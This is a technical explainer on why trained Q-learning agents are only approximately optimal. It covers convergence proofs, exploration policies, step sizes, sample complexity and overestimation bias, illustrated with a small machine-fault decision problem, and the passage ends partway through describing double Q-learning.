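# Why trained reinforcement learning agents are only approximately optimal: convergence, exploration and errors in rare situations

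## What does a reinforcement learner learn, and in what ways can the result be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the environment returns a new situation, called the state, and a number, called the reward. Over many steps, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the best-known methods and has an unusually strong guarantee. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the method finds the optimal values if, among other conditions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

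A trained agent is usually only approximately optimal, because training is finite and, in any large environment, most situations occur rarely or never. How far the agent is from optimal, why, and in which situations it makes mistakes are separate questions, and answering them requires a few definitions.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking a in s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If rewards are random, r(s, a) is their average. At the start, the agent doesn't know P or r.

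Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value. What the agent should maximise is the expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0 only the next reward matters. An agent that receives +1 at every step for ever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This quantity, the discount horizon, is roughly the number of future steps that count. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, call it the effective horizon, as many papers do, although a quite different measure also bears that name.

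A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it from any starting state. Every finite Markov decision process with discounting has at least one optimal policy.

### Q-values

The Q-function lets the agent compare actions whose consequences may lie far ahead. For a given policy, Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Q* is the Q-function for optimal behaviour. Watkins and Dayan point out that there may be several optimal policies but there is only one Q*.

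An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. It would not need to plan or know the transition probabilities, because Q* already includes expected future rewards. The policy that takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value in each state is called the greedy policy. It is optimal if the estimates equal Q*, and otherwise it may or may not be.

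Q* satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation. In words: the value of an action is its average immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that comes next, averaged over the states that might come next. In symbols:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over s′ with probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The equation determines Q* even though Q* appears on both sides, because the right-hand side can be treated as an operation that turns any Q-function into another, and Q* is the only function that this operation leaves unchanged. Q-learning gradually approximates Q* from noisy samples.

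### The fault example

A very small decision problem is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The example here is a machine that nearly always runs without trouble. It has two states, Normal and Fault, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | the only one available | +1 | Fault with probability 0.001, otherwise Normal |
| Fault | stop | 0 | Normal |
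| Fault | continue | +1 with probability 0.9, −100 with probability 0.1 | Normal |

The only real decision is the one in Fault. Both actions there lead back to Normal, so the future after "stop" is worth exactly as much as the future after "continue", and the comparison comes down to the immediate reward. For "stop" that is 0. For "continue" the expected reward is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1

and "stop" is therefore optimal.

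The example is difficult for a learner because the state that calls for a decision comes up about once in a thousand steps, and when it does, the wrong action gives a higher reward than the right one nine times out of ten.

### How Q-learning estimates the values

With P and r in hand, one could compute Q* directly from the Bellman equation. Q-learning does without them, which is why textbooks class it as model-free. In its original form it keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, filled at first with arbitrary numbers. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in s′. The algorithm then changes one entry of the table:

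Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received on this step. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a one-sample version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The bracket is the target minus the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 5.5. The update leaves every other entry unchanged.

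When rewards and transitions are random, a single target is unreliable, so the updates must average over many targets, with weights that depend on the step size α. If α is 1/n at the nth update of an entry, the estimate is the plain mean of all n targets. A constant α gives recent targets more weight. With α = 0.1, the newest target has a weight of 0.1 and the one before it 0.09, while the arbitrary starting value still has a weight of about 0.35 after ten updates (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This hardly matters for a state-action pair that comes up at every other step, but the estimate for a pair that comes up only ten times in training still depends heavily on its starting value.

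The target itself contains an estimate, max Q(s′, a′). Updating one value estimate from another, instead of waiting for a completed outcome, is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step, and it carries information about a distant reward back from state to state. Errors spread back in the same way. If the value of s′ is wrong, the targets for every action that leads to s′ are wrong too, however often the agent takes those actions.

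### Acting by one policy, learning about another

During training the agent can't simply follow the greedy policy, because its value estimates are still poor and an action may look bad only by chance. Instead it follows a behaviour policy, which chooses the actions during training and so determines which data the agent learns from. A common choice is the ε-greedy policy, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses to introduce Q-learning. With probability 1−ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. If the random pick is uniform over all k actions, including the greedy one, each non-greedy action has probability ε/k.

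The update rule, however, does not include ε. Its target uses the maximum estimated value over actions in the next state, even if the agent then takes a different action. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of optimal behaviour from data that some other behaviour produced, which is why researchers call it off-policy. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that an on-policy method estimates the value of the policy the agent is currently following. The standard example is Sarsa, which has the same update rule as Q-learning except that it uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum.

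In a classic exercise, an agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The exploration rate stays at 0.1, so one step in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off because of a random step. Sarsa counts the random steps as part of the policy it is evaluating and learns a longer path away from the edge. The Sarsa agent collects more reward during training, but the Q-learning agent has the better route with exploration switched off. A low score during training can therefore come from exploration alone, even when the learned values are correct, so one has to say whether a claim about an agent's performance refers to the policy with or without exploration.

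Q-learning is off-policy, but what it learns still depends on its behaviour policy. It updates the entry for a state and action only when the agent takes that action in that state. The maximum in the update rule doesn't correct entries for actions the agent never takes.

### Four sources of error

When training stops, something usually still separates the learned values or policy from the optimal ones. Call this the residual error, from whatever cause. For the values, the standard measure is the largest gap anywhere in the table,

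Δ = max |Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|

with the maximum over all pairs of state and action. This is the value error, and Li and colleagues state their results in terms of it. It is a severe measure, because one bad entry in a state that hardly ever occurs counts in full. It also differs from a measure of behaviour. Estimates that are all too high by the same amount have a large Δ and still produce the optimal greedy policy.

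Residual error has four main sources: too few samples, missing coverage, representation error, and optimisation that is unfinished or unstable.

The simplest source of error is too few samples. Averages over a handful of random outcomes are unreliable, and an agent that has tried "continue" three times in Fault may well have seen only +1. The update also takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to exceed the maximum of the true values, so the targets tend to be too high. In the main setting that Li and colleagues study, a simulator supplies one fresh sample for every state-action pair in every round, and a table stores the results. Every pair gets the same amount of data and the table can hold Q* exactly, so the remaining error comes from the limited number of rounds.

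Real agents have no such simulator updating every entry equally. They follow a single path under their behaviour policy, visiting some state-action pairs often and others rarely or never. Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that matter for the policy in question. In the fault example, an agent that always stops in Fault never learns anything about "continue" there, and a training run that never enters Fault leaves both of that state's entries at their starting numbers. The line between poor coverage and too few samples isn't sharp, since a pair the agent has visited only twice suffers from both. The distinction still matters because a longer run of the same kind adds samples only for pairs the agent visits under its behaviour policy.

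A table can hold any set of values, but it needs an entry for every state-action pair, which is infeasible for a game like backgammon with around 10²⁰ positions. For problems of that size, researchers replace the table with a function that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are pairs, now usually a neural network. Such a function can't represent every Q-function. If it can't represent Q*, even the best possible setting of the network leaves a gap, called the representation error. Suppose the function's inputs describe a machine too coarsely to tell a harmless fault from a dangerous one. The function must then give "continue" the same value in both cases, however much data it is trained on. Watkins noticed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with representations other than a table.

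Training can fail to find the right values even when the network could express them and the data are good enough. It may stop too early or be unstable. *Quantum enhancements for deep reinforcement learning in large spaces* (2019) traces the instability of Q-learning with neural networks to two features that ordinary supervised learning lacks. The targets move because they depend on the network's own changing estimates, and successive samples resemble one another because they come from one agent on one path. Before the deep Q-network (DQN), researchers widely thought neural networks were unsuitable for learning values. DQN combined Q-learning with a neural network and added techniques to address both problems.

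These sources of error are hard to tell apart in a trained agent because they all produce wrong values in the same function, and bootstrapping spreads those errors. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) separates the effects of function approximation, sampling error and nonstationarity (the moving targets and shifting data) through a kind of unit testing, using oracles that supply exactly what a learner would normally have to estimate. The paper has no separate category for coverage. This section treats it separately because the remedy is different data, rather than the additional data that sampling error calls for.

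"Approximation error" sometimes means the whole difference between the learned Q-function and Q*, and sometimes only the part that the choice of function class makes unavoidable. Li and colleagues use "approximation" of the optimal Q-function in the wide sense, and their setting has zero representation error by construction. Fu and colleagues use "function approximation error" for the error that comes from using a function in place of a table. A reader who mistakes the wide sense for the narrow one may wrongly conclude that a bigger network would have removed an error that came from a state the agent had hardly ever visited.

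## Under what conditions does Q-learning converge?

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry in the agent's table converges to its optimal value Q*(s, a), with probability 1, if the following conditions hold:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and its transition probabilities and average rewards never change.
- The agent stores a separate value for every state-action pair.
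- Rewards are bounded, meaning that no reward is ever larger in size than some fixed number.
- The discount factor γ is below 1.
- The agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

"With probability 1" means that failures to converge are conceivable but have probability zero, like a fair coin landing heads forever. The theorem sets no limit on how long the values take to become reasonably accurate.

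Watkins and Dayan regard endless updates as the most important requirement. The updates need not come from one continuous path, so a simulator that jumps from state to state can supply them. The reason for choosing an action doesn't matter either, so Q-learning converges to Q* even if the agent acts at random forever.

*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gives a more general proof. It requires rewards to have finite variance instead of being bounded, so it also covers unbounded rewards such as normally distributed ones. The earlier proof implicitly assumes that the schedule of updates is fixed in advance. This rules out agents that use what they have learned to choose where to explore, as ε-greedy agents and nearly all others used in practice do. Tsitsiklis allows the choice of the next update to depend on the whole past, but not on future random outcomes.

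Both proofs also cover γ = 1 for tasks that end. Watkins and Dayan assume that the agent sooner or later enters an absorbing state, one that it never leaves and that yields no further reward, whatever it does. Because there are finitely many states, there is then some number of steps m within which the agent ends up there with at least some probability q > 0, from any state and under any actions. If no reward exceeds R in size, the total reward can't exceed

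mR + (1−q)mR + (1−q)²mR + … = mR/q

so the chance of ending does the job that discounting did before. Tsitsiklis needs only one policy that is certain to reach the end, provided that every policy without that certainty has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state, and that the estimates stay bounded. This admits problems such as finding the shortest route through a road network with uncertain travel times, where a driver could also go round in circles for ever.

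### Which step sizes qualify?

Write αₙ for the step size at the nth update of a given pair. The two requirements are

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, works through the learning rates αₙ = 1/nᵖ in his course notes. The sum 1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … is infinite for p ≤ 1 and finite for p > 1. The learning rates must have an infinite sum, so p ≤ 1. Their squares, 1/n²ᵖ, must have a finite sum, so 2p > 1. Both conditions hold for any p with 1/2 < p ≤ 1, including p = 1, which gives the plain mean.

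Step sizes that shrink too fast freeze the estimate before it has got anywhere. Suppose they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Each update multiplies the weight of the starting value by 1 − αₙ, so the weight that remains in the end is

(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = 1/2

Half of an arbitrary starting number stays in the estimate for ever, no matter how much data arrives.

The condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum limits noise, and violating it does less harm than violating the other condition. Step sizes proportional to 1/n^p with p between 0 and 1/2 violate it, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they don't necessarily fail. When an entry averages samples with a fixed mean, its expected squared error still goes to zero because the step sizes do. At p = 0 the step size is constant, and the noise remains.

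The speed of convergence also depends on what n counts. In the scheme above, it counts updates of one particular pair. A simpler program might use a single clock for the whole table and set α = 1/t at step t. In the fault example, an agent that has an exploration rate of 0.1 and prefers "stop" is in Fault about once in 1,000 steps and picks "continue" there with probability 0.05, so it updates that entry about once in 20,000 steps. After T steps, the step sizes for the entry add up to roughly ln(T)/20,000. This sum goes to infinity, as the theorem requires, but it has to reach about 1 before the weight of the starting value falls to 37%. That takes about e²⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than 8,600 digits. If n counts updates of the pair, the first update has α = 1 and removes the starting value completely.

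### Why the proof works

The argument combines a shrinking error with an average over noise.

Suppose that a Q-function differs from Q* by at most Δ in every entry. Now replace every entry by the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The immediate reward is the same for Q and for Q*, so the new error in an entry comes only from the next state:

γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) − max Q*(s′, a′) ]

If two lists of numbers differ by at most Δ in each position, their largest elements also differ by at most Δ. The new error is therefore at most γΔ. Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks distances in this way a contraction. Halving the value error takes at most seven rounds with γ = 0.9 and at most 69 with γ = 0.99.

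Q-learning can't carry out this operation exactly, because each update uses only one random reward and one random next state. In a simpler problem, an estimate X follows the rule X ← (1−α)X + αξ, where the samples ξ are bounded and all have the same mean. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) relies on the Robbins–Monro theorem, a classic result that X converges to that mean with probability 1 under the two step-size conditions. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so the estimate can move any distance from its starting point, and their squares have a finite sum, which limits the total noise that the updates add.

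In Q-learning the mean of the targets moves, because the targets contain estimates that are changing. Tsitsiklis handles this in rounds. Suppose that from some time on every entry is within D of its true value. The mean of each entry's targets is then within γD of that value. After enough further updates of every pair, the old errors fade and the noise averages out, so every entry comes within a little more than γD of its true value. The next round starts with this smaller bound as D. Every pair must be updated infinitely often because there are infinitely many rounds, and each one requires many more updates of every pair.

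Watkins and Dayan took another route, which also helps to picture a half-trained agent. They write each step of the agent's experience on a card and stack the cards in order, with the starting values on the bottom card. The stack defines a game. To take action a in state s, the player goes down from the top to the first card on which the agent took a in s. With a probability equal to the step size of that update, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state recorded there. Otherwise the player continues down to the next matching card. Used cards never go back on the stack, so the game ends at the latest when the player reaches the bottom card and collects a starting value.

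The agent's current table contains exactly the optimal values for this game. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment, and so do its optimal values. Before training is finished, the agent therefore has correct values for a game built from its own experience. For example, if the agent has tried "continue" in Fault three times and received +1 each time, then with α = 1/n it values "continue" correctly for a game in which "continue" is safe.

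Replaying the same experience doesn't remove the discrepancy. Watkins and Dayan note that a learner that endlessly reuses its recorded experience learns the actions that are optimal for the sample it observed, which may not be optimal in the actual environment.

### What fails without each condition

Q-learning can settle on wrong values if it stops visiting some state-action pairs. If the behaviour policy in the fault example always chooses "stop" in Fault, the entry for "continue" keeps its starting value. The true values are about 9.99 for Normal, 8.99 for "stop" and −0.11 for "continue". If the table starts at 0, the untouched entry is off by only 0.11 and the greedy policy still stops, but only because the starting value happens to be lower than the value of "stop". If the table starts at 20, the greedy policy continues. The error also spreads to Normal, whose target includes the larger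 of the two Fault entries, so its estimate settles at 10.09 instead of 9.99. This effect is small only because Normal leads to Fault once in a thousand steps. An action that always led to Fault would inherit nine tenths of the error in Fault's best value.

In general, no algorithm can avoid this requirement on visits. Two environments that differ only in the outcome of an action the agent never takes produce the same data, but the optimal action may differ between them. Watkins and Dayan therefore argue that, under the random conditions of their theorem, no method could guarantee an optimal policy with weaker requirements on visits.

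A constant step size satisfies the first sum and violates the second. Each update then lets in as much new noise as the last. If a single target has variance σ², the variance v of the estimate settles where one more update leaves it unchanged:

v = (1−α)²v + α²σ², which gives v = ασ²/(2−α)

The reward for "continue" has a standard deviation of about 30. With α = 0.1, the estimate for "continue" keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 7, however long the agent trains. Without the future value that both actions share, "stop" is worth 0 and "continue" −9.1. If the estimate starts at the correct −9.1, 22 consecutive rewards of +1 lift it just above 0, and the greedy policy switches to the wrong action. The probability that a given series of 22 tries yields only +1 rewards is almost 10%. With α = 0.01, the estimate's standard deviation drops to about 2, but the starting value still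 has a weight of 37% after a hundred updates.

A constant step size is sometimes the right choice. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, there is no noise to average out, and α = 1 works well. A constant step size also suits an environment that changes over time, because a step size of 1/n makes the learner adapt more and more slowly. After 10,000 updates of a state-action pair, a new target has a weight of only 1/10,000.

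The Markov assumption fails when something the agent can't observe affects what happens next. Suppose the −100 in Fault isn't pure chance after all. It occurs exactly when the machine is worn, the agent has no sensor for wear, and wear depends on how hard the agent has been running the machine. If one fault in ten finds the machine worn, the average reward for "continue" is −9.1, as before. Under gentler use, with wear in one fault out of two hundred, it is

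0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100) = +0.495

and "continue" now looks better than "stop". The table has one entry for "continue" in Fault, and there is no single correct number to put in it. What the learner finds depends on how it behaved while learning, and its values may stop being right as soon as it behaves differently. Even with the worn and unworn cases in the right proportions, the average hides the best policy, which is to stop only when the machine is worn.

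Humphrys remarks that in practice nobody applies Q-learning to a true Markov decision process. People use the method because they don't know the transition probabilities, so they can't know whether the process is Markov and hope that it is close enough.

The average reward must also be finite, because otherwise there is no value to converge to. If γ = 1 and the task never ends, the machine that earns +1 at nearly every step has an infinite total, and the estimates grow without limit. The proof also requires a separate entry for each state-action pair, so that an update in one state doesn't change the values of others. A later section covers what happens without separate entries.

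### Optimal values and exploring behaviour

Q-learning converges when the entries in its table approach Q*, and the greedy policy is optimal once every entry is close enough. In Fault, where the true values of the two actions differ by 9.1, both entries only need to be within 4.5 of their true values. Humphrys observes that the best action often has the highest estimate surprisingly early, long before the values settle. He bases this on experience, and he also constructs environments where it fails. In one of them, reaching the only large reward takes two successive actions, each of which succeeds one time in a hundred.

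However, the agent doesn't follow the greedy policy while it learns. With a permanent exploration rate of 0.1, it takes "continue" in one Fault out of twenty and loses an average of 9.1 each time, even if its value estimates are perfect. Stopping exploration ends these losses, but the agent then gets no new data on actions with lower estimated values, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) showed that a behaviour policy can keep exploring forever and still become greedy in the limit. The paper calls such a policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The policy must try every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and must become greedy with probability 1 as time goes to infinity.

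An ε-greedy policy is GLIE if the exploration rate at the nth visit to a state is c/n, for some c between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from every state to every other. The rate goes to zero, so the policy becomes greedy. But the sum c + c/2 + c/3 + … is infinite, so by an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent tries each action infinitely often. Singh and colleagues give a second example, Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here β has to grow as the logarithm of the number of visits to the state, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in that state. If β grew much faster, the agent would try some actions only finitely many times.

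"Infinitely often" can still be extremely rare. Take c = 0.9 in the fault example and an agent that already prefers "stop". Over the first thousand visits to Fault, which take about a million steps, the expected number of tries of "continue" is

0.45 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000) ≈ 3.4

The agent needs about 2.5 billion visits to Fault before it can expect to have tried the rarely chosen action ten times. The step sizes must also be based on visit counts here. If they were based on a step count t shared by the whole table, both the exploration rate and the step size would shrink roughly as 1/t. Their product would then shrink roughly as 1/t², so the step sizes for the rarely chosen action would have a finite sum.

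### Sarsa, and the value of a policy that keeps exploring

For Q-learning, GLIE is an optional extra that makes the behaviour optimal along with the values. Sarsa depends on it, because its values reflect the exploration. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa converges to Q*, and its behaviour to an optimal policy, if the behaviour policy is GLIE and the usual conditions on table, rewards and step sizes hold. Their proof writes Sarsa's target as the Q-learning target plus a correction,

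γ [ Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, b) ]

where a′ is the action taken and the maximum is over all actions b. The correction is zero whenever a′ is greedy. As exploration dies out, its expected size goes to zero, and what remains is the convergence proof for Q-learning.

If the exploration rate stays fixed, Sarsa also converges, but to values that rank the actions by how good they are for an agent that keeps exploring at that rate. This ranking can differ from the one in Q*. Singh and colleagues show this with a deterministic problem that has three states, two actions called l and r, and γ = 0.9. In state y, the better action for an agent that never explores is r, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. But r exposes the agent to state z, where one of the actions lowers the return, and an agent that explores half the time will sometimes take that action by accident. For that agent, l is the better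 choice in y, at 58.8 against 58.6. These margins are tiny, but Singh and colleagues say the difference can be greater in other environments. The cliff walk is a more dramatic example.

Q-learning would settle on action r in state y whatever the exploration rate, but r is the wrong choice if the agent keeps exploring half the time after training.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge an oddity in their result for permanent exploration. The step sizes must still go to zero, so in the limit the agent keeps losing reward by taking exploratory actions from which it no longer learns anything.

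At the other extreme, an agent never explores on purpose. Sarsa and Q-learning then have identical update rules, and neither is guaranteed to converge to optimal values in general. Training without deliberate exploration has still worked very well in some cases, including the backgammon program that Singh and colleagues call the world's finest. The convergence conditions are sufficient for every finite problem, but a particular problem may need much less.

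### Newer results

The early proofs require step sizes that depend on how often each state-action pair has been visited, which practitioners rarely use. Several more recent analyses drop this requirement but assume a fixed behaviour policy, whereas in practice the policy changes with the value estimates. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) removes both restrictions for tabular Q-learning, as a by-product of its work on linear function approximation.

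The behaviour policy, called ε-softmax, picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The proof needs a policy that changes smoothly with the estimates, whereas an ε-greedy policy changes abruptly when a different action's estimate becomes the highest. The step size at step t is α/(t + t₀)ᵖ for all state-action pairs, with 1/2 < p ≤ 1 and a sufficiently large t₀. The theorem also requires that an agent acting at random can get from any state to any other and is not locked into a fixed cycle.

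Under these conditions, the expected value of Δ², the squared value error, goes to zero at a known rate. For p = 1, it falls at best about as fast as ln(t)/t, and more slowly if the constant α is too small. For p below 1, the slowest term falls almost as fast as 1/t²ᵖ⁻¹, so p = 0.8 gives roughly 1/t⁰·⁶. The agent's behaviour still doesn't become optimal, because ε stays above zero.

The constants in these bounds depend on the environment, and rare states affect them strongly. The proof by Liu and colleagues replaces the contraction factor γ with 1 − (1−γ)d, where d is the smallest long-run share of steps that any state-action pair can have under the behaviour policies considered. In the fault example with ε = 0.1, if the random reward is replaced by its average, d is about 0.00005 and the factor is 0.999995 instead of 0.9.

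Q-learning can converge without step sizes based on visit counts only because of discounting. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, studied tasks that never end and have no discount, where the aim is to maximize the average reward per step. Adding the same number to every Q-value doesn't change the policy, so they ignore such shifts when they measure the error. They assume a fixed behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability, and an environment in which the undiscounted Bellman operator is still a contraction once shifts are ignored. If the step sizes are based on visit counts and multiplied by a large enough constant, the expected squared error after k steps falls as 1/k, up to logarithmic factors. With one step size for the whole table, Q-learning in general converges to the wrong values. The exception they give is a behaviour policy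 that visits all state-action pairs equally often.

This is because undiscounted values never stop changing. If the average reward is positive, all entries keep rising, and the differences between them settle only if they rise at the same rate. An entry that the agent seldom updates can rise as fast as the others only if each update is larger, which requires the entry to be further below its targets. It therefore ends up too low relative to the others.

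The effect can reverse a decision. In the fault example with a shared step size, suppose the behaviour policy takes "continue" in 95% of Faults. In the limit, "continue" is then about 517 below Normal and "stop" about 9,655 below it. The greedy policy chooses "continue" only because the agent took "stop" less often, even though "stop" is better by 9.1. With discounting, the entries do converge, and the average change in each entry is then zero, regardless of how often the agent updates it.

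## How large is the error after a finite number of samples?

The convergence proofs assume infinitely many updates, but training stops after a finite number. In the late 1990s, Kearns and Singh asked in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* what Q-learning guarantees after a finite number of actions. Researchers now usually state such guarantees as a sample complexity, which is the number of samples needed to bring the value error below a chosen level Δ with high probability in every decision problem of a given size. The hardest such problem determines this number, so most problems need fewer samples.

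### Learning from a simulator

The easiest setting to analyse is the synchronous one, in which a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in each round. Li and colleagues proved that Q-learning then needs about

|S||A| / ((1−γ)⁴Δ²)

samples, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a Δ of at most 1, and it leaves out constant factors and logarithms. Each round uses |S||A| samples, so the cost per pair is 1/((1−γ)⁴Δ²). Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the discount horizon takes sixteen times as many.

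Li and colleagues also constructed a problem on which the number of samples Q-learning needs grows as (1−γ)⁻⁴, so a better proof can't improve the exponent. The best worst-case rate any method can achieve is (1−γ)⁻³, and model-based methods achieve it. They use the samples to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, then solve the Bellman equation for the estimated model. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) reaches the same rate with a modified Q-learning that periodically freezes a reference table, estimates its targets accurately from a large batch of samples, and then learns only the difference from that reference. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), model-based methods are optimal even when data are very scarce, but they need more memory and computation. It is still unknown whether any model-free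 method can match them in all regimes while keeping its memory advantage.

Take γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1. Values can then be as high as 100, so Δ is a thousandth of their range.

| Method | Samples per pair | With γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, step size 1/n | 2^(1/(1−γ)) / ((1−γ)⁴Δ²) | 10⁴⁰ |
| Q-learning, step size 1/n^0.8 | 1 / ((1−γ)⁵Δ^2.5) | 3 × 10¹² |
| Q-learning, step size suited to γ | 1 / ((1−γ)⁴Δ²) | 10¹⁰ |
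| Best possible | 1 / ((1−γ)³Δ²) | 10⁸ |

The first two rows come from Even-Dar and Mansour's *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003). The step size 1/n satisfies the conditions for convergence, but it introduces an extra factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even-Dar and Mansour gave a simple example in which the exponential dependence on the discount horizon is unavoidable with this step size.

With a step size of α = 1/n, the error can shrink very slowly because of bootstrapping, which means that each target includes the current estimate. Suppose a state has a single action, which gives no reward and leads back to the same state. The correct value is 0, but the entry starts at 1. Each target is γ times the current entry, so the nth update multiplies the entry by 1 − (1−γ)/n. After T updates, roughly 1/T^(1−γ) of the starting value remains. With γ = 0.99, that is 87% after a million updates, and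 halving the starting value takes about 2¹⁰⁰ updates. Even the first update, with α = 1, only lowers the entry to 0.99, because its target is computed from the old estimate.

With the step size 1/(1 + (1−γ)n), the same entry falls to exactly 1/(1 + (1−γ)T), or 0.0001 after a million updates. Li and colleagues analyse this kind of step size and a constant one of about (1−γ)³Δ², which has to be set in advance for the desired accuracy. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) studies a step size that falls linearly to zero at the planned end of training. The effect of the starting values then shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, faster than with 1/n^p, but the remaining error shrinks at a rate similar to that with 1/n^p.

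### Overestimation

Li and colleagues also show that when each state has only one action, the number of samples Q-learning needs grows only as (1−γ)⁻³. With more than one action, the maximum in the update rule adds another factor, which is 100 in the example above.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate of their values is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two averages +0.5, because it is −1 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages about +0.998. Q-learning's targets include the largest estimated action value, so they are biased upward in the same way.

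The hard problem that Li and colleagues constructed has four states, with at most two actions in each. State 0 gives no reward, and the agent can never leave it. States 1 and 2 give +1 at every step and lead back to themselves with probability p = (4γ−1)/(3γ), and otherwise to state 0. State 3 gives +1 forever and is included only to simplify the proof. State 2 has one action, and the two actions in state 1 have identical effects. The agent therefore can't make a wrong decision, but the values are still hard to learn. With γ = 0.99, the agent moves from state 1 to state 0 about once in 297 steps, and the true value of state 1 is 75.

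A rough calculation with a constant step size α shows where the fourth power comes from. Let b be the average amount by which the larger of the two estimates in state 1 exceeds their mean. Because state 1 mostly leads back to itself, this excess keeps feeding back into the targets and builds up to b/(1−γp), which is 75b for γ = 0.99. The noise in the estimates is proportional to √α, and so is b, which makes the total excess about 129√α in this example. The estimated value of state 1 is therefore about 1.3 too high with α = 0.0001 and about 0.13 too high with α = 0.000001. With the smaller step size, however, a starting error of 75 takes about half a billion updates per pair to fall below 0.1.

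For other discount factors, the excess grows as √α/(1−γ)^1.5, so keeping it below about Δ requires α to be at most about (1−γ)³Δ². The starting values take about 1/((1−γ)α) updates to fade, which is 1/((1−γ)⁴Δ²) updates at that step size. With a single action there is no maximum, so only ordinary noise remains. It grows as √α/(1−γ), which allows a step size of (1−γ)²Δ² and reduces the number of updates to 1/((1−γ)³Δ²).

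Overestimation can also make an agent choose bad actions. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette with γ = 0.95. The player can place any of 170 different one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earns nothing. Walking away is optimal, so a typical bet is worth about −$0.05. After 100,000 updates of every action with step size 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With step size 1/n^0.8, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64. A greedy player using either set of values would keep betting forever. The overestimates are larger with step size 1/n because early errors fade very slowly. With γ = 0.95, over half of an error shared by all the bets' values remains after 100,000 updates.

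Van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning as a remedy. It keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. To update A, the algorithm finds the action a* that A rates highest in the next state, but takes the value of that action from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γQ_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

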